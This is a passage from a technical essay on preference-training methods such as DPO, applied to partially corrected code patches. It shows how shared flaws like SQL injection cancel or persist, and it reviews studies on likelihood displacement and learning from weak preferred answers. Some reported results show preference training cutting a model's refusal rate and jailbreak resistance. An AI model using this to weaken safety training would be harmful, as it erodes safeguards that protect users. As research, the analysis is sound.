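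We can split each version into three parts. The opening $a$ runs through `start = `. Next come the changed tokens, which are `page` in the agent patch ($c_0$) and `(page - 1)` in the merged version ($c_1$). The ending $b$ runs from `* size` to the end of the function. Log probabilities add up along the text, so

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_1 \mid x, a)}{\pi_\theta(c_0 \mid x, a)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, a, c_1)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, a, c_0)}$$

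The opening has the same context in both versions, so its log probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels exactly. The injection flaw in the query is part of this opening. Moving the whole opening into the prompt would not change the loss.

At the first changed token, the model chooses between `(` and `page`. The difference between the two gradients there is +1 for the bracket's score, −1 for the score of `page` and 0 for every other token. To compare this with the imitation step in the previous section, suppose that the step size times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is 1. The bracket's log odds then rise by 2, raising its probability from 5% to 28%.

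The extra-row flaw is in the ending, which follows different code in the two versions. Training raises the `+` after the corrected line and lowers it after the original line. A language model represents each context as a list of numbers, called a *hidden vector*, and computes the scores of the next tokens from it. Let $\rho$ be the similarity of the two hidden vectors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If both vectors have length 1 and training changes only the weights that turn them into scores, one step changes the log odds of the `+` after the corrected line by

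$$2\big[(1-p_1) - \rho\,(1-p_0)\big]$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the `+` after the corrected line and $p_0$ its probability after the original line. The contexts differ by only a few characters, so $\rho$ is probably high. The last two rows of the table use $\rho = 0.95$.

| Place in the function | Token | Before | After an imitation step | After a DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the body | `query` | 80% | 86% | 80% |
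| Owner's name in the query | `'` | 70% | 81% | 70% |
| First row of the page (corrected) | `(` | 5% | 26% | 28% |
| End of the slice, after the corrected line | `+` | 60% | 77% | 61% |
| End of the slice, after the original line | `+` | 60% | 76% | 59% |

The small gap in the last column can grow if the model treats the two contexts differently. In the extreme case of $\rho = 0$, one step raises the probability of `+` to 77% after the corrected line and lowers it to 40% after the original one. The model is then more likely to add a row at the end when it gets the first row right. The overall rate of this flaw at first falls from 60% to 51%, because the model still writes the original line most of the time. After a second step of the same strength, the model mostly writes the corrected line, and the rate rises to 67%.

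Training doesn't directly penalize leaving out the check, because neither version contains it. A check at the start of the body would put `if` where both versions have `query`, and the pushes on that choice cancel, as they do for the rest of the opening. A check could also come after the edited line, where the pushes nearly cancel, as they do for the extra row. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. In its analysis, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the training pairs, such as a page function with the check.

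Their theorem doesn't account for similar answers sharing weights, which mattered in their experiment. After one DPO step on a single pair, the probability of most other answers barely changed, but one that resembled the preferred answer became noticeably more likely. A page function with a safe query resembles the merged version, and so do many functions with the injection. So although DPO doesn't directly encourage or discourage the query flaw, training may still change how often it appears, and we can't tell from the gradient on this pair whether it would become more or less common.

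The cancellation helps when other reviewers fix the flaw. As with loss masking, patches where reviewers overlooked a pasted name don't pull the model back towards pasting, so the patches where reviewers replaced the name make the placeholder steadily more likely. Training also becomes one-sided on matters of taste, because only the changes reviewers make affect the model.

### When the shared flaws stop cancelling

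The exact cancellation requires the loss to give both versions equal weight. Several popular variants don't.

Some developers add an imitation term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$, to keep the preferred answer from becoming less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this term adds an upward push on the preferred answer as a whole. In a partially corrected patch, that push also applies to the remaining flaws, and it can be much stronger than the preference part. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses $\beta = 0.1$ and an imitation weight of 1 in one version of its method. At the start of training, the preference gradient is then multiplied by 0.05 and the imitation gradient by 1, so the query flaw would be treated almost the same as in ordinary SFT.

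SimPO, another variant, drops the reference model and divides each log probability by the length of the answer in tokens:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_1|}\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_0|}\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed target for the lead. If the merged version has 220 tokens and the agent patch 200, each token of the shared opening has a weight, apart from $\beta$, of

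$$\frac{1}{220} - \frac{1}{200} \approx -0.00045$$

Because the sign is negative, training makes the opening less likely, a tenth as strongly as it raises the probability of the tokens found only in the merged version. This discourages the injection and the correct code in the opening equally. If the reviewer had instead shortened the patch from 220 tokens to 200, the sign would be positive and training would reinforce the injection. Training therefore discourages shared flaws when reviewers add checks and reinforces them when reviewers delete redundant code, regardless of what the reviewers thought of the flaws.

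KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which Wu and colleagues list among the methods often used for code, takes single examples labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. A company could therefore use it on patches that reviewers merged unchanged, which a pairwise preference loss can't use. But training on a merged version labelled desirable raises the probability of all its tokens, as imitation does. If the agent's patch is also in the data as an undesirable example with equal weight, the two examples' effects on the opening text they share cancel at the start of training. Later they cancel only approximately, because the strength of each effect depends on how far that version's probability has moved from the reference model's. If the undesirable examples come from other tasks, nothing in the data offsets the increase on this task.

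A reward model trained on single patches has a similar problem. Suppose a company trains it to predict whether a project merged or closed a patch, and 20% of merged patches contain pasted names but only 10% of closed ones do, perhaps because small database tasks are easy to merge. Going by this feature alone, a pasted name doubles the odds of a merge. The reward model would learn to give patches with pasted names higher scores, and reinforcement learning with that reward would train the coding model to paste names more often. A reward model trained on pairs compares the agent patch with the merged version, and since both contain the pasted name, the comparison gives no reason to favor it.

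Cancellation also doesn't apply to a flaw that the reviewer introduces, because the flaw appears in only one version. If the reviewer wraps the database call in a `try` block that hides every error, DPO makes the block more likely and the plain call less likely. The same applies to an inadequate repair, such as the filter that deletes `--` from names. DPO correctly trains the model to prefer the filter to no repair, but it doesn't directly make the placeholder more likely, because neither version contains it.

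### When the merged version itself becomes less likely

As the example from Yin and colleagues showed, the DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. Researchers have often seen this in practice, and Razin and colleagues named it *likelihood displacement*.

Corrected patches are an obvious suspect because the two versions are so similar. The formula for the extra row shows one way it could happen. Suppose the model is surer of some later token after the corrected line ($p_1 = 90\%$) than after the original one ($p_0 = 60\%$), perhaps because the original line made the function look unusual. With $\rho = 0.95$, the change in log odds after the corrected line is

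$$2\big[0.1 - 0.95 \times 0.4\big] = -0.56$$

and the token's probability there falls from 90% to about 84%. The push down from the agent patch is stronger than the push up from the merged version, and the contexts are too similar for the model to keep them apart. If this happens at many later positions, the merged version can lose more than it gains from the bracket. It would happen to correct code and to flaws alike.

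Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with short answers and little data. They had small models say in one token whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. In every setup they tried, the preferred token's probability dropped at some point in training, by 21 to 96 percentage points. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

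Their explanation is geometric. Each token has its own vector, and its score depends on how well this vector matches the hidden vector of the context. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction that leads from the rejected token to the preferred one. For example, suppose "Never" is at −3 on a scale of agreement, "No" is at −2 and "Yes" is at +2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector up the scale, which lowers the score of "Never" the most, lowers the score of "No" somewhat less and raises the score of "Yes". The lead of "No" over "Never" grows, which reduces the loss, but both fall relative to "Yes".

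Razin and colleagues also prove that if the hidden vector stays fixed in this single-token case, the preferred token can't lose probability. So my simplified bracket step, where only two scores change, could not have shown the effect.

For longer answers, they derived a similarity measure called the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $S_1$ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred answer and $S_0$ the sum along the rejected one, then

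$$\text{CHES} = S_1 \cdot S_0 - \lVert S_1 \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the hidden vectors freely, so Razin and colleagues also tested the prediction. They took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of similarity and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores, though they gained probability in the groups with low scores.

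Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, predicted displacement much less well. Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. But when Razin and colleagues grouped the UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the preferred answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were minor. The number of words two answers share does not determine how similar their hidden vectors are.

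Corrected patches could still be a problem, because different models wrote the UltraFeedback answers independently, and even the closest pairs may be less alike than two versions of one function. Razin and colleagues also use a version of the score that replaces the sums with averages, to remove the effect of answer length. For two nearly identical functions, the averages are almost equal and this score is close to zero. For two answers whose averages have length 1 and a similarity of 0.5, it is −0.5. Corrected patches would therefore probably rank near the top in a mixed collection, and a filter that keeps only low scores would discard most of them.

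Later work has mostly looked for ways to keep such pairs. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number slightly below 1. This made the preferred answers more likely than under DPO but reduced their lead over the rejected ones. In a partially corrected patch, it also reinforces the query flaw, because the shared opening no longer cancels. With a factor of 0.95, 5% of the upward push on the flaw remains.

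*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, did better on UltraFeedback than two earlier remedies for displacement, one of which adds an imitation term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that pairs of similar answers may contain useful information even when a loss based on the lead extracts it poorly. Its method looks for small changes to the model's weights that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A change that made both versions of the page function less likely would fail this test, although it could reduce the DPO loss.

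Kim and colleagues trace part of the problem to interference between pairs. When they trained on a single pair, the preferred answer gained probability and the rejected one lost it, as expected. When they took one step on many pairs at once, many of the preferred answers lost probability. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between answers to different prompts. A test on one corrected patch may therefore not predict the result of training on thousands.

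### Where the probability goes

If the merged version loses probability, other functions must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their most worrying example involves safety training. They had two chat models write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so those pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the share of requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an imitation term also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

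Razin and colleagues note that earlier studies found that DPO lowered scores in mathematics, where few answers are correct and almost any displacement is harmful. Code may be more vulnerable for the same reason, since few of the possible page functions are correct. The model might, for example, learn the change from `page` to `(page - 1)` too broadly and start subtracting 1 in projects that number pages from 0.

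But the merged page function isn't correct, so a drop in its probability isn't necessarily bad. Displacement would be an improvement if the probability went to functions with the right first row and a safe query. The loss doesn't favour those functions over ones with a different bug. We can't determine which has happened from the merged version's probability, so we would need to sample functions from the trained model and test them.

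### Aiming the loss at the faulty lines

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on code, because their training pairs also come from corrections. They had GPT-4o write programming tasks with solutions and tests, then debug each failing solution for up to five rounds. On the first attempt, 36.7% of solutions passed their tests, and after five rounds 67.5% had passed. They used the passing version as the preferred example and a randomly chosen earlier version as the rejected one. Filtering out trivial changes left 59,000 pairs, which they call CodeFlow.

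Their method, Target-DPO, compares the two versions line by line. It keeps every token of the preferred version in the loss, but only the changed lines of the rejected version:

$$m_{\text{target}} = \beta\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{1,t} \mid x, y_{1,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1,t} \mid x, y_{1,<t})} - \sum_{t \in D_0} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0,t} \mid x, y_{0,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0,t} \mid x, y_{0,<t})}\right]$$

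$D_0$ is the set of tokens in the rejected version's changed lines. The loss is $-\log \sigma(m_{\text{target}})$. The table shows the average of nine coding benchmark scores, each the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Target-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
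| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 55.3 |

Ordinary DPO didn't raise the average score of any of the three models, even though every preferred example passed its tests. Wu and colleagues think this is because the overlap between the versions makes it hard for the model to identify the differences that matter. The derivation above suggests a narrower explanation, since shared tokens before the first edit cancel and so can't confuse the model. The problem more likely comes from the tokens after the edit, or from displacement more generally, but benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell.

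The penalty seems to work better when it covers only the changed code. When Wu and colleagues also penalised one or two unchanged lines on either side of each change, CodeQwen's average on six of the scores fell from 69.6% to 64.1%, slightly below its level before training. *Focused-DPO* (2025), which also concentrates preference training on the error-prone parts of a program, reports a 42.86% relative improvement on the hardest problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

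Much of Target-DPO's gain seems to come from training on the preferred code rather than from comparing it with the rejected code. Averaged over four groups of benchmark scores, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved about 53% of problems before training, 61% after SFT on the failing versions, 63% after SFT on the passing versions alone, and 65% after Target-DPO with an added imitation term. The model had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so it may have learned mostly how to answer in the expected form, which it can learn almost as well from buggy programs as from correct ones.

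For a partially corrected patch, Target-DPO removes the cancellation that protects against the query flaw. It reinforces the merged version's query line at full strength, as imitation does, and the matching line in the agent patch no longer offsets this. The same applies to the extra row and to a body that begins without a check. Target-DPO penalizes only the original `start` line.

This matters less in CodeFlow, where the preferred versions had passed their tests, though some may still have bugs. Wu and colleagues read 100 sets of tests and found them correct but fairly simple, possibly missing some edge cases. Tests like these might well catch the extra row but could easily miss the injection.

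The obvious fix is to compute the loss only on the lines that differ between the preferred and rejected examples, which excludes any flaw they share. Wu and colleagues tried this, and the model lost so much of its ability to write code that they could not benchmark it properly. They conclude that the model needs to learn from complete, correct programs. A partially corrected patch can supply the changed lines, but because it still contains bugs, the complete, correct program has to come from another source.

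## Experiments with flawed preferred examples

The preferred programs in the CodeFlow experiments had all passed their tests. Researchers who deliberately trained models on flawed preferred examples mostly used ordinary text, so their results apply only partly to code.

### Users who fix only some of the problems

Misra and colleagues ran the closest test. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, write summaries and emails based on articles. Each kind of article had a list of preferences, such as "brief" or "second person narrative", which the model never saw. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, played the user and edited each response to suit the list.

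A *strong user* edited for every preference on the list. A *weak user* chose only some of the preferences each time, so the text kept some of its shortcomings, like a partially corrected patch. Each type of user supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training.

The researchers tested the trained models on 200 new requests per task, always with the strong user, because a weak user would have missed some of the remaining flaws. The table shows the edit cost (lower is better), here counted in words and divided by the length of the response.

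| Training | Summaries, weak users | Summaries, strong users | Emails, weak users | Emails, strong users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| DPO, edited text over original | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Copying the strong users' summaries cut the cost from 0.95 to 0.54, but copying the weak users' summaries barely helped. The difference was much smaller for emails.

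With weak users, DPO beat SFT on both tasks, but only the email result is solid. On summaries, the three SFT runs varied by more than the 0.10 gap between the methods. That gap disappeared when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user at test time (0.77 for SFT and 0.78 for DPO). DPO kept its lead on emails in the same test, at 0.30 against 0.39 for SFT.

DPO failed badly on summaries from strong users. Its edit cost was 1.08, or more than one user change for every word of the response, which was worse than with no training. Misra and colleagues had noticed that models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so they cut off every method's output once it began to repeat. Likelihood displacement could explain the failure, but edit costs alone aren't enough to establish this. Whatever the cause, complete corrections did not guarantee that a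 preference loss would work.

### What the theory assumes about reviewers

Misra and colleagues had predicted that weak users would hurt SFT more than DPO. They model the user as $q(y_1 \mid x, y_0)$, the probability of editing $y_0$ into $y_1$. They compare the trained model with an ideal model $\pi^*$, which minimizes the expected edit cost plus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

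The *balance assumption* connects the two:

$$\frac{q(y_1 \mid x, y_0)}{q(y_0 \mid x, y_1)} = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0 \mid x)}$$

Suppose the ideal model is 99 times as likely to write the page function with the corrected `start` line as with the original one. Reviewers must then be 99 times as likely to make the correction as to undo it. If they make it half the time, they must also break a correct line about 0.5% of the time. If reviewers behave this way, their edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, with lower edit cost counting as higher reward, which justifies using DPO on them. Real reviewers may well not, since someone who knows that pages start at 1 would hardly ever undo the correction.

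The theory also assumes that a user can turn any response into the best one in a single edit with probability at least $\gamma$, which is smaller for weak users than for strong ones. Let $D$ be the distance between the agent's distribution of responses and the ideal model's, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Misra and colleagues prove that editing reduces this distance to at most $(1-\gamma)D$. If $D$ is 0.8, the distance after editing is at most 0.6 when $\gamma$ is 0.25 and at most 0.76 when $\gamma$ is 0.05.

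SFT learns to produce the edited responses, so more data brings the model closer to them and no closer to the ideal. If $\gamma$ is the same for every task, the bounds on how far each trained model falls short of the ideal simplify to

$$\text{SFT: } \;\varepsilon + O\big((1-\gamma)D\big) \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of records grows and $O$ hides a constant factor. DPO has no extra term because it uses only the direction of each edit. It may need many more records, though, if the training pairs poorly cover what the trained model might write.

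The definition of the ideal model doesn't account for flaws that no reviewer ever fixes, because they add nothing to the edit cost. A coding model could therefore match this ideal perfectly and still paste names into queries.

The experiment also doesn't test the case where reviewers never look for a flaw such as an SQL injection. The weak users chose different preferences each time, so every preference got some attention across thousands of edits. They were more like reviewers who notice an SQL injection some of the time.

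### Why adding SFT helped with summaries and not emails

For summaries from weak users, combining the two losses reduced the edit cost to 0.36, far below what either achieved alone. For emails, the combination reached 0.49, hardly better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect that the result depends on the weight $\lambda$ of the SFT term. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and kept the settings that gave the highest probability to 200 user edits held back from training. They acknowledge that this probability may not predict the edit cost well. If the held-back edits also came from weak users, choosing settings this way would favour models that reproduce the weak users' omissions.

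SFT also had more room to help on summaries, where DPO alone did little. There, the SFT term may have kept the model close to sensible text. On emails, DPO had already cut the cost by almost a third, and adding SFT could pull the model back towards half-edited emails. The strong-user results fit this explanation. Adding SFT left the email cost at 0.34 when the edits were complete, but raised it from 0.34 to 0.49 when they were partial. The combined models also tended to repeat text, however, so the SFT term had not fully fixed DPO's problem.

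Misra and colleagues also tried choosing between all the trained models during use. A simple algorithm favoured the model whose outputs had needed the fewest edits so far and occasionally tried the others. With weak-user data, this gave edit scores of 0.44 for summaries and 0.37 for emails (lower is better), close to the best method on each task.

### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

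Weak users still improved on the model's first attempt. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can improve when even the preferred answers are no better than what it already writes. They hypothesized that the difference in quality within a pair, the "delta", can be enough.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers measured quality only by the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. The researchers had it write answers with a fixed number of headings, then trained it on those answers.

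| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to copy answers with three headings made it write fewer headings than before, but training it to prefer three headings to two made it write far more than any answer in its training data had. In Geng and colleagues' example, the preference-trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. A coding model trained on patches where reviewers keep adding checks might similarly learn to add unnecessary checks.

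The last row is the most relevant to remaining flaws. If more headings are better, both answers in each pair had the same flaw, since three is fewer than the model usually wrote. SFT on three-heading answers taught the model this flaw, but DPO barely changed the number of headings, as expected if features shared by both answers cancel out. The evidence is limited because the two answers were separate texts and the number of headings is a much simpler feature than a security flaw. But it suggests that DPO can avoid teaching a shared flaw without removing it.

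Geng and colleagues then tested general quality. They removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as good as Llama 3 or better, and trained two Llama models on the rest. On eight benchmarks, the 3B model's average rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO but fell to 54.0 with SFT on the preferred answers. The 8B model's average rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO but fell to 56.1 with SFT. In another test, the 8B model improved slightly, to 64.3, when it learned to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Reversing the preferences lowered its score to 63.2.

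The largest experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Its developers' preference data come from strong models, with GPT-4o choosing the better answers. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, used as the preferred examples, with answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the developers' data. Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 57.5.

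### Mixed results on code and pairs that hurt

The coding results are less impressive. HumanEval measures whether short Python functions written by a model pass a set of tests, and HumanEval+ adds more tests. The table compares the models that wrote the preferred answers with Tülu after training on those answers.

| Training pairs | HumanEval, preferred model | HumanEval, trained Tülu | HumanEval+, preferred model | HumanEval+, trained Tülu |
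|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.2 | – | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 79.7 | 84.7 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 83.0 | 83.7 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 90.5 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 81.7 |
| Original Tülu data | – | 84.7 | – | 80.8 |

Every set of pairs lowered the HumanEval score, and all but one raised the HumanEval+ score. The pairs with the best overall result don't test the hypothesis on code, because Qwen 2.5 3B was already better at coding than Tülu. Of the two preferred models that were no better than Tülu at coding, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lowered both scores, while Llama lowered HumanEval and raised HumanEval+. In the UltraFeedback experiment, DPO lowered the HumanEval+ scores of both Llama models by about a point, though their averages rose. These changes are small, but they give little reason to expect that training on weak preferred code improves a model's coding.

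A preferred answer can also be better overall but worse in one respect. Training Tülu on the Qwen 3B pairs lowered its average score for resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so Tülu may have learned this weakness from the pairs. Training on the original Tülu data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so this can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer who corrects the page number but adds a new bug would create a similar pair.

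Geng and colleagues trained on 21 combinations of Qwen models to see what else affected the results, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Larger rating gaps between the preferred and rejected answers gave better results up to a gap of about 0.55 points, after which the benefit levelled off. A partial correction that leaves most of the flaws may produce a much smaller gap.

Training on two of the combinations made Tülu worse, even though the preferred answers in both came from the 72B model. The rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, Tülu became less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect this was harmful because even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own.

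Developers have since used the idea on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes answers that no longer helped a model as SFT examples but improved it further when paired with much worse answers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on the same pairs at first left its model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The developers fixed this by switching off two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the parts of the model.

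It is still unclear which differences between preferred and rejected examples improve a model most. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) attributes gains on reasoning tasks more to better reasoning steps than to correct final answers. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Merged patches usually contain no written reasoning, so these gains may not carry over to them.

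### Why a gap can point in the right direction

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts points into two classes. We can represent such a classifier by an arrow. Its accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the angle between its arrow and the correct one grows from 0° to 180°, so a classifier that is 36° off is right 80% of the time.

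Suppose an 80% accurate student learns from two teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%. For each point, training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$ are the two teachers' arrows, the student moves on average in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_1}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert} - \frac{\theta_0}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert}$$

Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the teachers' angles to the correct arrow. They are 0.588 and 0.309 here, so the difference has a component of 0.279 towards the correct arrow, although both teachers are worse than the student.

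The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which do the most harm when they resemble the student's. Let $\alpha_s$ be the student's cosine, and $N$ the overlap between the student's error and the difference in the teachers' errors. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)(1 - \alpha_s^2) > \alpha_s N$$

Errors in random directions hardly overlap when the arrows have many dimensions. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student. But training must stop early enough, or the student also learns the teachers' errors.

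Corrected patches differ from this set-up because the model being trained often wrote the rejected version itself. If we let the student be its own worse teacher, the condition becomes

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_s k$$

where $k$ is the cosine of the angle between the student and the better teacher. Since $k$ is at most 1, this always holds when the student is better than chance and the teacher is better than the student. The theory is therefore favourable to corrections of a model's own work, without any assumption about random errors. But the guaranteed gain grows with the square of $\alpha_1 - \alpha_s k$, so a slight correction guarantees very little. The result also concerns overall accuracy. Errors that both versions share mostly drop out of the difference, so a coding model could improve on average and still write as many SQL injections as before.

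### Training on wrong answers only

Earlier, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tried training with no correct answers. They collected answers from three models to four kinds of question, none of them about programming, and discarded every correct one. GPT-4o scored the rest for how wrong they were. The researchers kept the pairs with the largest differences in score and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO to prefer the less wrong answer in each. For comparison, they also trained it on pairs with a correct preferred answer.

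| Task | Correct before training | After pairs of wrong answers | After correct over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling three blanks with facts | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path through a network | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Writing biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | not reported |

On the shortest-path task, training on pairs of wrong answers worked at least as well as training on pairs with a correct one. A path of length 8 is better than one of length 11 even if the shortest has length 5, and a model that keeps looking for shorter paths can reach the right answer.

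The task with three blanks looks more like the page function, since an answer can be partly right. On that task, wrong answers raised accuracy by only one point, while correct ones raised it by 23. Even when Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong answers by how many blanks they had right, accuracy reached only 58.1%. The test sets had about 40 to 60 questions each, so differences of a few points could be chance, but a gap of over 20 points probably isn't. If the flaws left in a patch affect training as wrong blanks did, partial corrections will be a poor substitute for complete ones.

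### Revisions and anchored losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used pairs that look more like corrected patches. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. The researchers compared these revisions with UltraFeedback pairs, in which most of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama.

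They proposed two losses. Write $r_1$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much the preferred answer's probability has changed since training began, and $r_0$ for the same quantity for the rejected answer. Then

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_1) + \sigma(r_0), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_1) - \sigma(r_1 - r_0)$$

*APO-zero* makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and suits training where the preferred answers are better than the model's own. *APO-down* makes both less likely, especially the rejected one, and suits training where the model's own answers are already better than the preferred ones.

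The researchers measured the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. They saved 18 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) in each run. The table gives the best and the average change in percentage points.

| Preferred answers | Loss | June test, best | June test, average | August test, best | August test, average |
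|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 |
| Mostly from weaker models | APO-zero | +0.80 | −1.99 | +4.65 | +1.26 |
| Mostly from weaker models | APO-down | +2.70 | +0.64 | +4.80 | +3.52 |
| Revisions by GPT-4 Turbo | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| Revisions by GPT-4 Turbo | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| Revisions by GPT-4 Turbo | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 |

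As predicted, APO-down did best when the preferred answers were mostly weaker than the model's, and APO-zero did best on the revisions. The best scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the same test they report, but the averages support the same conclusion. The August test does too, although APO-down and APO-zero had almost equal best scores on the weaker answers in that test.

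A loss that suits the merged version's overall quality may still be wrong for a particular flaw. In the page example, APO-zero's effects on the pasted name cancel at the start of training, but each push weakens as that version's probability moves away from its starting value. If $r_1$ has risen to 0.5 and $r_0$ has fallen to −1.5, the upward push (0.235) is stronger than the downward push (0.149), so training now reinforces the pasted name. With APO-down, the net push on the shared opening is always downward, so training discourages both the SQL injection and the sound code around it.

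D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write new answers from scratch and used those as the preferred examples. DPO on these pairs lowered the June score by 5 points even at the best checkpoint, and APO-zero lowered it by 1.7. These pairs were some of the most harmful, although the same strong model had also supplied the most helpful ones. The researchers conclude that pairs work better when the two answers differ mainly in what makes one of them better. This is encouraging for merged patches, because a reviewer's edit often changes little besides the flaw.

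### How close these pairs are to merged patches

The preference pairs in the four studies differ from pairs built from merged patches in who wrote the preferred version, how similar it is to the rejected one, and whether the two share flaws.

| Pairs | Who wrote the preferred version | How it relates to the rejected one | Shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues, weak users | A model playing the user | An edit of the same text | Yes, from the preferences the user ignored |
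| Geng and colleagues | Usually a somewhat better model | A separate answer | Only by coincidence, except in the heading experiment |
| Yao and colleagues | One of three models | A separate answer | Possibly, since both are wrong |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, revisions | A much stronger model | A revision of the same text | Any that the stronger model missed |
| Partially corrected patches | A person or an agent | An edit of the same code, often small | Yes, by definition |

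Misra and colleagues' weak users are the best match for partially corrected patches, mainly because their edits leave known shortcomings in both versions. But the model playing the user ignored part of the list at random, whereas reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of flaw repeatedly.

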